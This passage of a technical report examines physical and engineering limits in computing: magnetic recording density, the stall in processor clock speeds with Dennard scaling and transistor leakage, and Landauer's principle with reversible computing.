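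The remedy is to make the grains larger than they need to be for storage. For the pure alloy, keeping the error rate to one per cent requires a stability ratio of 171 instead of 60. Richter and colleagues conclude that the ultimate density of heat-assisted recording is about 20 terabits per square inch. This figure assumes an improved version of the alloy, a field of 2 tesla and a disk that stores each bit in a single grain, with the grains arranged in a regular pattern and covering half the surface. Evans and colleagues get between 15 and 20 terabits per square inch with a field of 1 tesla.

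Other estimates differ more. *Bit Patterned Magnetic Recording* (2015) puts the limit for patterned disks at 2 to 3 terabits per square inch without heat or other assistance, and cites estimates from 4 to 20 with heat. The estimates of 20 terabits use sound thermodynamics, but they are engineering limits. Evans and colleagues themselves point out that a much stronger write field would raise the limit, and that short pulses of light can already reverse magnetisation in some materials with effective fields far above those of a conventional head.

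### Late drives and slower growth

*Heat assisted magnetic recording of bit patterned media beyond 10 Tb/in²* (2015) traced the basic idea of heat-assisted recording back almost 60 years. It reported that the first fully functional drive had only recently completed more than 1,000 hours of writing. That is about six weeks of continuous use, whereas data centres expect a drive to last for years.

Much of the difficulty was in heating a spot only tens of nanometres wide. Diffraction prevents an ordinary lens from focusing a laser that tightly, so the head carries a microscopic metal antenna that concentrates the light just above the disk. The antenna also gets hot, and it has to survive the heat within a few nanometres of a spinning surface.

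The 2014 roadmap described heat-assisted recording as the approach widely considered to be next. In 2017 Seagate, its main developer, still expected to launch drives in late 2018. Volume shipments began in early 2024, when Seagate announced 30-terabyte drives with more than 3 terabytes per disk. In the meantime, manufacturers increased drive capacity partly by filling drives with helium, which allowed more and thinner disks to fit in each one.

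Drive capacity has grown steadily since then. In early 2025 Seagate was increasing production of a 32-terabyte model and sending customers samples of drives with up to 36 terabytes on ten disks, according to a company release published by TechPowerUp. Bassani's *As data grows, Mozaic keeps scaling with it* (March 2026) announced that large cloud companies had qualified drives of up to 44 terabytes. ChannelLife Australia's *Seagate's Mozaic 4+ HAMR drives target AI data surge* (2026) reports that production had begun for two of those companies, and that Seagate called its platform the only heat-assisted one deployed at scale. Production of the 44-terabyte drives for the two companies was still increasing in October 2026, according to 鲍's *希捷电话会* (2026).

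A 44-terabyte drive with ten disks holds 4.4 terabytes per disk. The two sides of a disk have very roughly 17 square inches of usable surface, so the drive stores a little over 2 terabits of user data per square inch, more than 50 times the 1997 bound.

Density has since grown far more slowly than it did when that bound appeared. It went from about 25 gigabits per square inch in 2001 to nearly one terabit in 2017, an average of about 26 per cent a year. From 2017 to 2026 it grew by only about 10 per cent a year, after allowing for the space that error correction takes up. In 2000, Thompson and Best predicted that growth would begin to level off within ten years, and said they could not predict confidently beyond about 100 times the density of the time. A hundred times their figure of 10 gigabits is one terabit, close to the density at which perpendicular recording ran into difficulty.

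The trilemma probably explains much of the slowdown, since manufacturers had to wait for a technology that was late. But demand also changed in those years as flash memory replaced disks in most laptops, and only three large disk manufacturers remained. As with ferrite heads, the density record alone does not show whether progress slowed because the problem became harder or because less effort went into solving it.

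Capacity per disk has grown faster since heat-assisted drives arrived, rising about 19 per cent a year from 3 terabytes in January 2024 to 4.4 in March 2026. TechSpot reported in July 2026 that Seagate expected to send customers drives with more than 5 terabytes per disk for qualification in late 2027. The company demonstrated 6.5 terabytes per disk in its laboratory in 2024. Seagate's *The nanomarvels enabling the AI era* anticipates a demonstration of 10 terabytes per disk by 2028 and shows a gap of about five years between a demonstration and a product.

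If 20 terabits per square inch is the right ceiling for heat-assisted recording, the density of today's best drives can still increase about tenfold, or 3.3 doublings. That would take about 13 years at 19 per cent growth a year and 24 years at 10 per cent. Most of the increase depends on storing each bit on a single grain, and nobody sells disks that do this. Trantham lists ordered grains as a possible step towards such disks, but notes that manufacturers still need a cheap production method.

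## Processor clock speed: a limit that forecasters missed

Heat limits processors as well as magnetic disks, but forecasters made the opposite mistake about processors. A processor works in steps timed by an electrical pulse, and its clock speed is the number of steps per second. One gigahertz (GHz) is a billion steps per second. Intel's 8088 processor of 1979 ran at 0.005 GHz, and the speed of the company's PC chips rose more than 750-fold over the next 25 years, according to Gruener's *Intel cancels top-speed Pentium 4 chip*. That is about 30 per cent a year. Forecasters expected the rise to continue, but it nearly stopped in 2004.

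### Ten gigahertz by 2010

The industry published its expectations in the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS), to which more than 800 people contributed. Kahng (2002), who chaired the design group for the 2001 edition, presented that edition's figures in *ITRS-2001 Overview*. The projected clock speed rose from 1.7 GHz in 2001 to 4.0 GHz in 2004, 6.7 GHz in 2007 and 11.5 GHz in 2010, when chips were due to reach the 45-nanometre generation.

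In *Microprocessors for the New Millennium*, Gelsinger (2001) predicted that Intel's processors of 2010 would have a billion transistors and run at 20 to 30 GHz. The transistor count was about right, but the clock speed was too high.

The roadmap's clock speeds were accurate for three years. Intel (2004) announced a 3.4 GHz 90-nanometre Pentium 4 in February, and the line reached 3.8 GHz later that year, within 5 per cent of the forecast. Intel had promised a 4 GHz version, but postponed it in July and cancelled it in October. Semiconductor Digest (2004) reported that Intel's spokesperson gave no specific reason, while an analyst blamed power and heat. Markov also attributes the cancellation to heat, which would have required awkward cooling.

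The Register (2004) still predicted that Intel would probably pass 4 GHz in 2006. Intel did not sell a desktop processor with a standard speed of 4 GHz until 2014.

At the 45-nanometre generation, most processors ran at 3 to 4 GHz. In 2010 IBM used refrigeration to run its 45-nanometre mainframe processors at 5.2 GHz, still less than half the forecast speed. In 2024 Intel released a desktop chip that could reach 6.2 GHz in short bursts, and the leading desktop chips of 2025 peaked at about 5.7 GHz. The increase from 3.8 GHz in 2004 to 6.2 GHz in 2024 averages about 2.5 per cent a year.

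### Dennard's scaling rules

A voltage on a transistor's gate lets current flow through its channel. The threshold voltage is the gate voltage at which the transistor turns on, and the supply voltage powers the circuit.

Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974), in *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions*, worked out how to shrink a transistor without changing how it behaves. An engineer divides every dimension and every voltage by the same factor, κ, and multiplies the concentration of impurities in the silicon by κ. The consequences follow in order:

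- The electric field is voltage divided by distance, so it stays the same.
- The current and the capacitance, which is the charge the circuit stores per volt, both fall by κ.
- The switching time is proportional to capacitance times voltage divided by current, so it also falls by κ, and the clock can run κ times as fast.
- The power of each circuit is voltage times current, so it falls by κ².
- The area of each circuit also falls by κ², so the power per unit of area does not change.

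Dennard and colleagues tested the rules by making transistors with gate insulation 100 and 20 nanometres thick. When the researchers divided the larger transistor's voltages and currents by five, its electrical behaviour closely matched the smaller one's. They concluded that engineers could put many more circuits on a chip and leave the cooling problem "essentially unchanged".

The formula for switching power gives the same result:

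P = A × C × V² × f,

where A is the fraction of transistors that switch in each step, C is their total capacitance, V is the supply voltage and f is the clock speed. In one generation of chips, dimensions shrink to 0.7 of their previous size. Twice as many transistors then fit in the same area, each with 0.7 times the capacitance, and the clock runs 1.4 times as fast. If the voltage also falls to 0.7, power per area changes by a factor of 2 × 0.7 × 0.7² × 1.4, or almost exactly 1. If the voltage stays the same, power per area doubles.

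Chipmakers did not follow the rules closely even when they could. According to ITRS's *System Drivers* (2001), the supply voltage had fallen by only 15% in each generation, while clock speed had doubled. Under the formula, those changes double power per area every generation. Horowitz, Alon and colleagues, in *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS*, found that power per area had risen about 30-fold since the mid-1980s. Chips could tolerate this increase for a while because they had started out cool.

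### Sixty millivolts

Dennard and colleagues found one property that did not scale. A transistor still leaks a little current when it is switched off, and the leakage depends on temperature.

To switch the transistor off, the gate raises an energy barrier between the two ends of the channel. The share of electrons with enough thermal energy to cross a barrier of height E is proportional to e^(−E/kT), the same factor that determines how often magnetic grains flip. One extra volt of barrier adds an energy of one volt times q, the charge of an electron. The leakage therefore falls tenfold when the barrier rises by a voltage V such that e^(qV/kT) = 10, which gives

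V = (kT/q) × ln 10.

At room temperature kT/q is about 26 millivolts and ln 10 is about 2.3, so V is about 60 millivolts. Neither kT/q nor ln 10 depends on the size of the transistor.

At the minimum of 60 millivolts for each factor of ten, lowering the threshold by 120 millivolts multiplies the leakage by 100. Real gates need more than 60 millivolts because they control the barrier imperfectly. *Leakage Current* (Kim, Austin and colleagues, 2003) gives a figure of about 100 millivolts, which would make the increase about 16-fold. Heat makes the problem worse by raising the minimum to about 71 millivolts in a chip at 85°C.

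To make leakage scale like everything else, engineers would have to divide the absolute temperature by κ too. For the fivefold reduction that Dennard and colleagues tested, this means cooling the chip from room temperature to about 60 kelvin, or −213°C. With the 2-volt thresholds of 1974 there was plenty of room to reduce the voltage first. By 2001 most of that room was gone, as the roadmap's own plan for high-performance transistors shows:

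| Year | Clock speed (GHz) | Supply voltage (V) | Threshold voltage (V) | Leakage (microamps per micrometre of transistor width) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 1.7 | 1.2 | 0.190 | 0.01 |
| 2004 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 0.120 | 0.1 |
| 2007 | 6.7 | 0.7 | 0.050 | 1 |
| 2010 | 11.5 | 0.6 | 0.021 | 3 |
| 2013 | 19.3 | 0.5 | 0.003 | 7 |
| 2016 | 28.8 | 0.4 | 0.003 | 10 |

The planners had taken the physics into account. In their projections, the threshold voltage falls by 187 millivolts over the whole period and leakage rises a thousandfold, or tenfold for every 62 millivolts. But the resulting transistors were hardly usable, because a billion of those planned for 2016, each a tenth of a micrometre wide, would leak about 400 watts even when all were switched off. The planners intended to use such transistors only where speed mattered most.

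Lowering the supply voltage alone doesn't solve the problem, because a transistor's speed depends on how far the supply voltage exceeds the threshold voltage. Kim and colleagues give the speed as proportional to (V − Vₜ)^1.3 / V, where V is the supply voltage and Vₜ is the threshold voltage. With a threshold of 0.35 volts, cutting the supply from 1.2 to 0.8 volts makes the transistor about a third slower.

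Chipmakers therefore largely stopped lowering both voltages. Horowitz and colleagues date the change to the 130-nanometre generation, which went on sale around 2001. After that, raising the clock speed in the old way would have at least doubled the heat per square centimetre with each new generation.

### Who saw it coming

Engineers had warned about wires, leakage and total power, and only one of these warnings concerned the main obstacle to faster clocks.

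In *Interconnect scaling*, Mark Bohr of Intel (1995) warned that packing wires more closely increases the delay of signals, and that chips would need new conductors and insulators. He called wires "the real limiter" of high-performance chips in the paper's full title. Dennard and colleagues had noticed the underlying problem in 1974. A wire that shrinks in every dimension takes as long as before to respond, while the transistors at its ends get faster.

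Chipmakers replaced aluminium wires with copper and improved the insulation between them. Designers also let a signal take several clock cycles to cross the chip. ITRS concluded in 2001 that long wires no longer determined the clock speed, and left them out of its model. Bohr was right that wires would need new materials, but wires did not cause clock speeds to level off at 4 GHz.

The roadmap did allow for another limit, on how finely a processor's work could be divided. Half of the past growth in clock speed had come from faster transistors and half from dividing the work into shorter steps. By 2001 a step lasted about 26 times as long as a basic logic gate takes to switch, and the planners thought the practical minimum was 16 times. From the 90-nanometre generation on, they expected clock speed to rise only as fast as transistor speed, by about 17 per cent a year. Even so, they forecast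 11.5 GHz for 2010.

The warning about power appeared in the same documents as the forecasts. Gelsinger called the power that existing trends implied "prohibitively large for any practical application", and two pages later predicted clock speeds of 20 to 30 GHz. ITRS expected affordable air cooling to handle 50 watts per square centimetre by 2016, and calculated that chips built in the usual way would exceed that limit by a factor of more than 20.

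By the formula for switching power, the roadmap's targets for 2010 were already a problem. The roadmap projected that between 2001 and 2010 clock speed would rise by a factor of 6.8 and supply voltage would halve, which divides power by four. Wiring would also be spaced 3.3 times more closely, fitting 11 times as many transistors in the same area, each with about a third of the capacitance. Together these changes raise power per area 5.7-fold, if the same share of transistors keeps switching. A Pentium 4 of 2001 gave off roughly 30 watts per square centimetre, so its successor would have given off about 170. This estimate assumes that the supply voltage fell to 0.6 volts, but it stayed higher.

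The planners therefore knew about the limit in 2001, but they kept the clock speeds in the roadmap for several reasons.

The roadmap was partly a list of targets. In his slides, Kahng mentions a tension between "requirement" and "prediction", and uses the term "red brick" for a requirement that nobody yet knows how to meet. The clock speed of 11.5 GHz was a target for suppliers to work towards, but people inside and outside the process could easily read it as a forecast.

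Kahng recounts in *The ITRS Design Technology and System Drivers Roadmap* that the planners accepted a limit of 130 watts per chip in the 2007 edition and reduced the forecast growth in clock speed to 8 per cent a year. Actual product speeds were already flattening, but the planners felt that forecasting no growth would hold back improvements in transistors and circuits that other products needed. By 2013 the likely figure was 4 per cent. The planners had kept a number they had reason to doubt because they feared the effect Christensen suggested in the case of disk drives, that forecasting a plateau can help to cause one.

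Past experience also gave forecasters reason for optimism. In 1989 Intel had forecast 250 MHz processors for the year 2000, and by then they had passed 1,000 MHz. Design & Reuse (2001) reported that chipmakers were reaching the 2.1 GHz that the 1999 roadmap had set for that year. The industry had also overcome an earlier power crisis. In the 1980s chips with an older kind of circuit began to use more than 10 watts, and switching to the present kind, CMOS, cut the power about tenfold. In 2001 no similar replacement was close to production. Markov's criticism that forecasters assumed solutions before anyone had developed them fits this case well.

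### The leakage that did not take over

Forecasters made the opposite error about leakage. In *A Static Power Model for Architects*, Butts and Sohi expected leakage to account for half of a chip's power within three generations. Kim and colleagues used the roadmap's 2002 projections to show leakage overtaking switching power once features shrank below 65 nanometres.

Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, cite estimates that leakage rose from about 0.01 per cent of switching power when features were a micrometre wide to about 10 per cent at a tenth of that width. This trend led forecasters to expect that leakage would dominate power use by the late 2000s, but the paper concludes that this did not happen. One source it cites found in 2013 that switching still used most of the power, and another put leakage at less than 2 per cent of a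 processor's energy in 2014.

Fin-shaped transistors, or FinFETs, are part of the explanation. In a flat transistor the gate lies on top of the channel and has little control over current flowing deeper. In a FinFET the channel is a thin upright fin with the gate around three sides, so the gate can shut off nearly all of the channel. In 2001 the roadmap still classed FinFETs as "research devices".

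But Intel first sold chips with FinFETs in 2012, after the date by which leakage was predicted to dominate power use. Chipmakers had already controlled leakage in other ways. They cut the power to idle parts of the chip and used high-threshold transistors where speed was unimportant. From 2007, Intel also insulated the gate with a new material that could be used in a thicker layer, so less current leaked through.

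Most importantly, chipmakers stopped lowering the threshold voltage. Horowitz and colleagues explained in 2005 that designers choose the threshold to minimise total power at the speed they want. A lower threshold increases leakage but allows a lower supply voltage, which reduces switching power. Total power is lowest when leakage is about 30 per cent of switching power. Lowering the threshold further adds more leakage power than it saves in switching power, so designers have no reason to let leakage dominate in a busy chip.

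Both failed forecasts assumed that threshold voltages would keep falling as planned. Continued decreases would have allowed clock speeds to keep rising and would have increased leakage enormously. Neither forecast came true because threshold voltages stopped falling.

Chip designers still have to limit leakage. Ho and colleagues calculate that if each of the 80 billion transistors in Nvidia's H100, a chip used for AI, leaked a typical published amount, the chip would lose 520 watts. That is most of the power it is designed to use.

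### Whether the limit is physical

The 60-millivolt limit follows from thermal physics, and no choice of material or shape can avoid it in a transistor that works by raising a barrier against thermal electrons. Other kinds of switch are possible, so by the definition used here it is an engineering limit, like the top speed of walking.

Researchers have worked on two main types of transistor that could bypass this limit, known together as steep-slope transistors. A transistor that needed only 30 millivolts for each tenfold change in current could have half the threshold voltage with the same leakage. If the supply voltage also halved, switching power at a given clock speed would fall to a quarter.

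In a tunnelling transistor, electrons pass through the barrier by a quantum effect instead of going over it. The gate lines up the energies at which electrons can enter the channel, which excludes the unusually energetic electrons that cause ordinary leakage. Laboratory devices have needed less than 60 millivolts for a tenfold change in current, but mostly at very small currents, because few electrons tunnel. A small current charges the next gate slowly, so the transistor loses the speed that the lower voltage was supposed to preserve.

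A negative-capacitance transistor has a ferroelectric layer in its gate. The layer's internal charges can shift to amplify the gate voltage, so that a change of less than 60 millivolts at the gate moves the barrier by 60 millivolts. Researchers disagree about whether the steep slopes they have measured come from a stable effect that would work at processor speeds.

Neither type had displaced the ordinary transistor when TSMC and Intel started volume production of their newest generations in 2025. Those chips have gates that surround the channel completely, which brings them close to 60 millivolts but not below it.

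Cooling the chip is another way around the limit. At 77 kelvin, the temperature of liquid nitrogen, the 60 millivolts fall to 15. But refrigeration costs money and uses energy, and few buyers would accept it in a desktop computer.

The other part of the limit, the heat a chip can give off, depends even more on cost. Physics does not fix it at 50 watts per square centimetre or 130 watts per chip. Kahng describes the 130-watt figure as "market-driven", and the H100 exceeds both. Enthusiasts using liquid helium have run Intel desktop processors at just over 9 GHz, which is still below the roadmap's figure for 2010, so better cooling alone would not have made the forecast correct.

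The voltage stopped falling for physical reasons, and smaller transistors could then no longer run faster without producing more heat per area. The clock speed at which chipmakers stopped depended on how much customers would pay for cooling.

### More processors instead of faster ones

When Intel cancelled the 4 GHz chip, it moved engineers to processors with two cores, each a complete processor. ITRS had pointed out in 2001 that two cores running at half the clock speed and half the voltage can do the same work as one for a quarter of the power, which follows from the switching-power formula.

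In practice, the voltage can't fall that far because of the threshold. Under Kim and colleagues' approximation, halving the clock speed allows the voltage to fall by only about 35 per cent. The two cores then use 0.65², or 42 per cent, of the original power. That is still a large saving. The main drawback is that two cores need twice as many transistors, but chipmakers were still getting that increase with each new generation.

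The alternative was to use the extra transistors for a single, more complex core. ITRS reported that a new design typically took two to three times the area of the old one and ran only 1.4 to 1.6 times as fast. Two simple cores can nearly double the output of one if the work can be divided between them.

Often a job can't be fully divided among processor cores. Under Amdahl's law, if a tenth of a job has to run in sequence, adding cores can make it at most ten times as fast as on one core. A program written for one core gained little from a second, so after 2004 many programs no longer sped up automatically when their owners bought a new computer.

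Graphics and scientific calculations are much easier to divide among many arithmetic units. Gelsinger had predicted that a processor would perform a trillion operations per second in 2010. A graphics chip from AMD reached that peak rate in 2008 with 800 small arithmetic units and a clock speed of 0.625 GHz. A forecast of operations per second for this kind of work would have been about right, even though a forecast of clock speed was wrong by a factor of three or more.

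Parallel chips have the same heat limit. Once a chip uses all the power its cooling can handle, it can do more work per second only if each operation takes less energy.

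## The energy cost of computing: several limits, far apart

Estimates of the least energy an operation can use differ by many orders of magnitude, because some follow from thermodynamics alone and others assume a particular kind of chip. The best-known limit is Landauer's principle, which IBM physicist Rolf Landauer published in 1961. It states that erasing one bit of information gives off at least kT ln 2 of heat. At 300 kelvin, about room temperature, that is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip of 2023, used about 240 million times as much energy for each operation on 16-bit numbers.

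### Why erasing a bit gives off heat

Erasing a bit means resetting it to a fixed value, such as 0, whatever its value was before. The standard argument that this requires energy uses entropy, a measure of how many states a system might be in. A memory that is equally likely to hold 0 or 1 has an entropy of k ln 2. After the reset only one state is possible, so the entropy is zero. By the second law of thermodynamics, total entropy cannot fall on average, so the surroundings must gain at least k ln 2. At temperature T, they gain that much entropy by absorbing kT ln 2 of heat.

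Ordinary logic routinely loses information. An AND gate outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1, so an output of 0 could have come from any of three pairs of inputs. With random inputs, the gate loses about 1.2 bits per operation.

Cooling the computer does not lower the overall minimum energy, even though temperature is the only variable in the formula. A perfect refrigerator that takes heat Q from a chip at temperature T₁ has to release Q × T₂/T₁ into a room at temperature T₂. If the chip gives off kT₁ ln 2 for each bit it erases, the room receives kT₂ ln 2, the same as if the chip were at room temperature.

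In *Experimental verification of Landauer's principle linking information and thermodynamics*, Bérut, Arakelyan and colleagues (2012) tested the principle on a glass bead two micrometres wide. A laser switching between two points in water held the bead in one of two neighbouring energy wells, which stood for 0 and 1. The barrier between the wells was more than 8 kT high, enough to keep the bead in place for about 3,000 seconds on average. To erase the bit, the researchers lowered the barrier to 2.2 kT, moved the water to drag the bead towards the chosen well, and raised the barrier again. They averaged the heat released over more than 600 cycles.

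The slower the erasure, the less heat it produced, down to a level close to kT ln 2. In their fuller account, *Information and thermodynamics*, Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto (2015) fitted a curve that levels off at 0.72 kT, compared with a theoretical 0.69 kT. The excess was about 8 kT divided by the duration in seconds, so a ten-second erasure produced more than twice the minimum heat. The limit applies to the average, and some single erasures gave off less heat because water molecules happened to push the bead the right way.

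Other groups have tested Landauer's principle in different systems. *Experimental verification of Landauer's principle in erasure of nanomagnetic memory bits* (2014) used tiny magnets, which are closer to practical memory than a bead in water. *Physical Foundations of Landauer's Principle* (2019) cites an experiment on a single atom.

The minimum also assumes that the erasure always works. Gammaitoni (2011), in *Beating the Landauer's limit by trading energy with uncertainty*, calculates that a reset that fails 20 per cent of the time needs only about a quarter of kT ln 2. By the same formula, a failure rate of one per cent saves 8 per cent of the energy, so tolerating errors saves little in a computer that has to be reliable.

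### The dispute about the derivation

Some physicists and philosophers doubt that Landauer's principle has been derived correctly. According to *Critical Remarks on Landauer's principle of erasure-dissipation* (2014), the two camps were not talking to each other. Porod, Ferry and other critics argue that a stored bit does not have k ln 2 of entropy to lose, because it is definitely 0 or definitely 1. They say the standard argument treats the bit as if heat had already scrambled it.

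The philosopher John Norton also rejects the entropy argument, but reaches the same minimum another way. In *The Simply Uninformed Thermodynamics of Erasure* (2025), he considers all the possible detailed arrangements of particles in the memory and its surroundings. The laws of mechanics never merge two arrangements into one. If a single procedure resets both 0 and 1, and leaves the surroundings looking the same in both cases, the final state must have room for the arrangements that began as 0 and those that began as 1. It therefore needs at least twice as many arrangements as either starting state, an entropy increase of at least k ln 2. This also answers Porod and Ferry, because the increase comes from using one procedure for both values, even if each bit has a definite value.

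Norton's main objection is that no device can reach Landauer's minimum, because molecular processes can run backwards by chance. If a process creates entropy ΔS, the odds that it has finished, rather than returned to its start, are e^(ΔS/k) to 1. An entropy increase of k ln 2, Landauer's minimum, gives odds of only 2 to 1. Odds of 20 to 1 require 3k, and odds of 10²⁰ to 1 require 46k, or 66 times the minimum.

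Myrvold (2020), in *Shakin' All Over*, answers earlier versions of this objection with a proof that includes the fluctuations. If resetting a 0 creates entropy δ₀ on average and resetting a 1 creates δ₁, then

e^(−δ₀/k) + e^(−δ₁/k) ≤ 1.

A device can reset one value of a bit while adding almost no entropy to its surroundings, but resetting the other value then adds more, and the average of the two never falls below k ln 2. Myrvold also argues that fluctuations do not stop real processes from coming arbitrarily close to this minimum.

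The two philosophers partly disagree about which energy use to count. Myrvold treats the equipment that controls the memory as external and leaves out its energy use. In the bead experiment, the laser beam alone carried at least 0.6 joules during a 40-second erasure, about 10²⁰ times the heat the researchers were measuring. Nobody has shown that a complete machine, including its controls, can work near the limit.

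Another objection concerns Maxwell's demon, an imaginary being that sorts fast molecules from slow ones and so seems to break the second law. Physicists often use Landauer's principle to explain why the demon must fail. John Earman and Norton object that this is circular if the principle itself depends on the second law. In *Notes on Landauer's principle, Reversible Computation and Maxwell's Demon*, Charles Bennett, an IBM colleague of Landauer's, calls this perhaps the best of the objections. The objection does not weaken the principle as a limit on computers, because the second law is about as well tested as any law in physics.

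Norton's argument would only raise the minimum energy for computers that erase bits, so kT ln 2 is a safe lower bound whether or not the argument is correct. The dispute matters more for computers that avoid erasing, because if every molecular step has to create several k of entropy to be reliable, avoiding erasure cannot bring energy dissipation close to zero.

### Computing without erasing

Bennett showed in 1973 that a computer does not have to erase anything. *The Fundamental Physical Limits of Computation* (Bennett and Landauer, 1985) explains the result with a logic gate that Edward Fredkin designed. The gate has three inputs and three outputs. The first input passes through unchanged. If it is 1, the other two swap places, and if it is 0, they go straight through. Anyone who knows the outputs can work out the inputs, so the gate loses no information. Engineers can build any logic circuit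 from such gates.

These circuits produce extra outputs that nobody needs, and erasing them would use as much energy as the design had saved. Bennett's solution was to copy the answer and then run the computation backwards. Each gate turns its outputs back into its inputs until the machine returns to its original state, with nothing left to erase.

Friction and electrical resistance still produce heat, but less of it when the machine runs slowly. Bennett and Landauer imagine balls moving through pipes filled with a thick fluid. The drag is proportional to the speed, so moving the balls the same distance at half the speed takes half the energy. They conclude that a computation with no time limit has no minimum energy requirement. *Physical Foundations of Landauer's Principle* describes an experiment that gives this some support, in which moving electric charge through a resistor without erasing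 information released much less heat than kT ln 2. Critics argue, for example in *Energy Requirement of Control* (2011), that thermal fluctuations can make a logically reversible computation physically irreversible.

Landauer's principle is a physical limit on erasing bits but an engineering limit on computing, because it applies only to computers that erase bits.

### What reversible computing costs

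Running a computation backwards requires either a lot of memory or a lot of extra steps. Thumann and Soloveichik (2026), in *Energy-optimal scheduling for clocked reversible computing*, analyse a computation as a chain of states in which the machine can save checkpoints. Suppose the chain has 1,024 steps. Their formulas give:

| Method | Checkpoints held at once | Steps, forwards and backwards | Erasures |
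|---|---|---|---|
| Erase each old checkpoint | 2 | 1,024 | 1,023 |
| Keep them all, then run backwards | 1,024 | 2,047 | 0 |
| Bennett's memory-saving method | 11 | 59,049 | 0 |

Bennett's memory-saving method repeatedly clears checkpoints by running part of the chain backwards, and recomputes them when it needs them again. Each additional checkpoint doubles the length of chain the method can handle but triples the number of steps. With 11 checkpoints, it uses less energy than erasing everything only if one erasure uses more energy than about 57 steps.

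The schedule that uses the least energy often includes some erasures. Thumann and Soloveichik find that if an erasure uses as much energy as eight steps and the machine can hold four checkpoints, it should erase one checkpoint in every four. Advancing the computation by four steps then takes the energy of 17 steps, compared with 36 if the machine erased every checkpoint. If an erasure uses less energy than a step, the machine should erase every checkpoint.

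Reversible circuits also have to run slowly. A conventional gate connects a wire to a fixed voltage, and half of the energy supplied turns into heat as the wire charges. The rest turns into heat when the wire discharges. An adiabatic circuit raises and lowers the voltage gradually and returns most of the energy to the power supply. For a wire with resistance R and capacitance C, charging to a voltage V over a long time t loses about

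(RC/t) × CV².

In an adiabatic circuit, taking twice as long over an operation halves the energy lost. *RENESIS* (2026), which describes a tool for designing such circuits, likewise gives a roughly one-to-one tradeoff between speed and energy.

Reversible circuits that return charge to the supply could save energy long before chips approach Landauer's limit. A circuit can return the charge only if it still holds the information needed to select an open path. An irreversible operation erases that information, so the circuit loses the whole switching energy, which is far more than kT ln 2.

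A reversible circuit that runs at a tenth of the speed uses about a tenth of the energy per operation, but doing the same work per second takes ten times as many circuits, and therefore more chip area. Reversibility also requires extra gates. In 2023, according to Ho and colleagues, an H100 cost about $30,000, and the electricity to run it for five years cost about $3,000. A buyer of ten slow chips at that price would have spent an extra $270,000 on hardware to save $2,700 on electricity. The trade-off improves where a data centre cannot get more electricity, or if chips become much cheaper.

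### Working hardware

The London start-up Vaire Computing has built a reversible chip called Ice River. Its power supply works like a pendulum, passing energy back and forth between itself and the logic. Engineers have built reversible logic since the 1990s, but Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy* reports that Ice River was the first chip to include both the logic and such a power supply.

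The savings so far are modest. In May 2025 Vaire said that early tests suggested it could halve the electricity for many computations, according to Kahn (2025). Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing* gives energy-recovery factors of 1.77 for a simple array of capacitors and 1.41 for an adder, at 500 MHz. If these factors compare energy use without and with recovery, the adder saved about 29 per cent, which agrees with the figure of around 30 per cent in TechRadar's *'More like a pendulum than a hammer'*. At their recent pace, ordinary chips improve by a factor of 1.41 in about 16 months.

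The chip was a demonstration made with an old 22-nanometre process. Vaire's chief technology officer, Hannah Earley, told eeNews Europe that the company had deliberately kept the logic simple and concentrated on the power supply. A second chip is meant to be competitive in speed and area too. FirstPrinciples reports that Vaire plans a commercially competitive chip by 2027 or 2028, and cites theoretical estimates that reversible chips could be up to 4,000 times as efficient as ordinary ones. Hänninen, Snider and Lent (2014) calculated a roughly tenfold saving in switching energy for adiabatic versions of standard circuits, using pessimistic assumptions about the transistors. Vaire says on its website that it believes all computation will be reversible in 15 years. That would require far larger savings than a 29 per cent cut in an adder's energy use.

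Superconducting circuits have come much closer to the thermodynamic minimum. *'Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics'* (Amir, October 2026) describes a superconducting memory bit that flips using an estimated five times the minimum energy. The bit works at −269°C, and refrigeration cancels much of its claimed millionfold energy advantage over today's chips. If the refrigerator needed 1,000 joules to remove each joule of heat, for example, the advantage would shrink to a thousandfold. In 2014 Markov described reversible superconducting circuits that used less than kT ln 2 per operation, but said they apparently could not be scaled up.

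### When ordinary chips would reach Landauer's limit

Nearly all computers still erase bits, and several researchers have forecast when computers will reach Landauer's minimum energy for doing so. Bérut and colleagues wrote in 2012 that a logic operation used about 1,000 times that minimum, and cited predictions that chips would reach it within a couple of decades. Ball (2012) quotes Eric Lutz, a member of the team, as saying that engineers "will soon have to face" the limit.

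The factor of 1,000 looks too low. Ho and colleagues give 10⁻¹⁶ to 10⁻¹³ joules for switching a gate in a modern chip, which is at least 35,000 times the minimum. If efficiency doubled every 2.7 years, closing even the smallest gap in that range would take about 41 years.

Demaine, Lynch and colleagues forecast in *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016) that the efficiency trend would reach the limit within 15 to 60 years. They started with a group of Intel processors that performed 1.2 trillion computations per second on 620 watts. They got 15 years by assuming that every computation erases a bit in each of 4.3 billion transistors, and 60 years by assuming that it erases only 64 bits.

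Their own inputs, including a doubling time of 1.57 years, give about 8 and 49 years. That doubling time is an average for 1946 to 2009, and progress had already slowed. Ho and colleagues cite a doubling time of 2.7 years since 2000, which lengthens the estimates to about 15 and 85 years. Even if everyone agreed on Landauer's principle, the forecast would still depend on the doubling time and on how many bits a computation erases.

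### An estimate for ordinary chips

Ordinary chips will probably stop improving well before they reach Landauer's limit, because a switch that used only kT ln 2 of energy would be too unreliable to use. With a barrier that low, thermal energy would give an electron about an even chance of crossing it.

Ho and colleagues estimated how far such chips could go. They considered arithmetic on 4-bit numbers, which are precise enough for some AI work, and added up the energy of the transistors and the wires:

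energy per operation = N × Q + N × C × L × V².

N is the number of transistors that switch, and Q is the energy of each switch. C is the capacitance of a metre of wire, L is the length of wire charged per switch, and V is the supply voltage. They left out leakage because it should be negligible by comparison. For each quantity they chose a range of values that a chip designed purely for efficiency might reach:

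| Quantity | Low | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy per switch (joules) | 3 × 10⁻²⁰ | 10⁻¹⁸ | Earlier estimates, equal to about 7 to 240 kT |
| Switches per operation | 30 | 3,000 | A bare 4-bit multiplier; one with control circuits and little idle time |
| Wire capacitance (farads per metre) | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | A tenfold improvement; today's value |
| Wire length per switch (nanometres) | 12.5 | 190 | Five times the smallest plausible transistor; five times the spacing forecast for 2037 |
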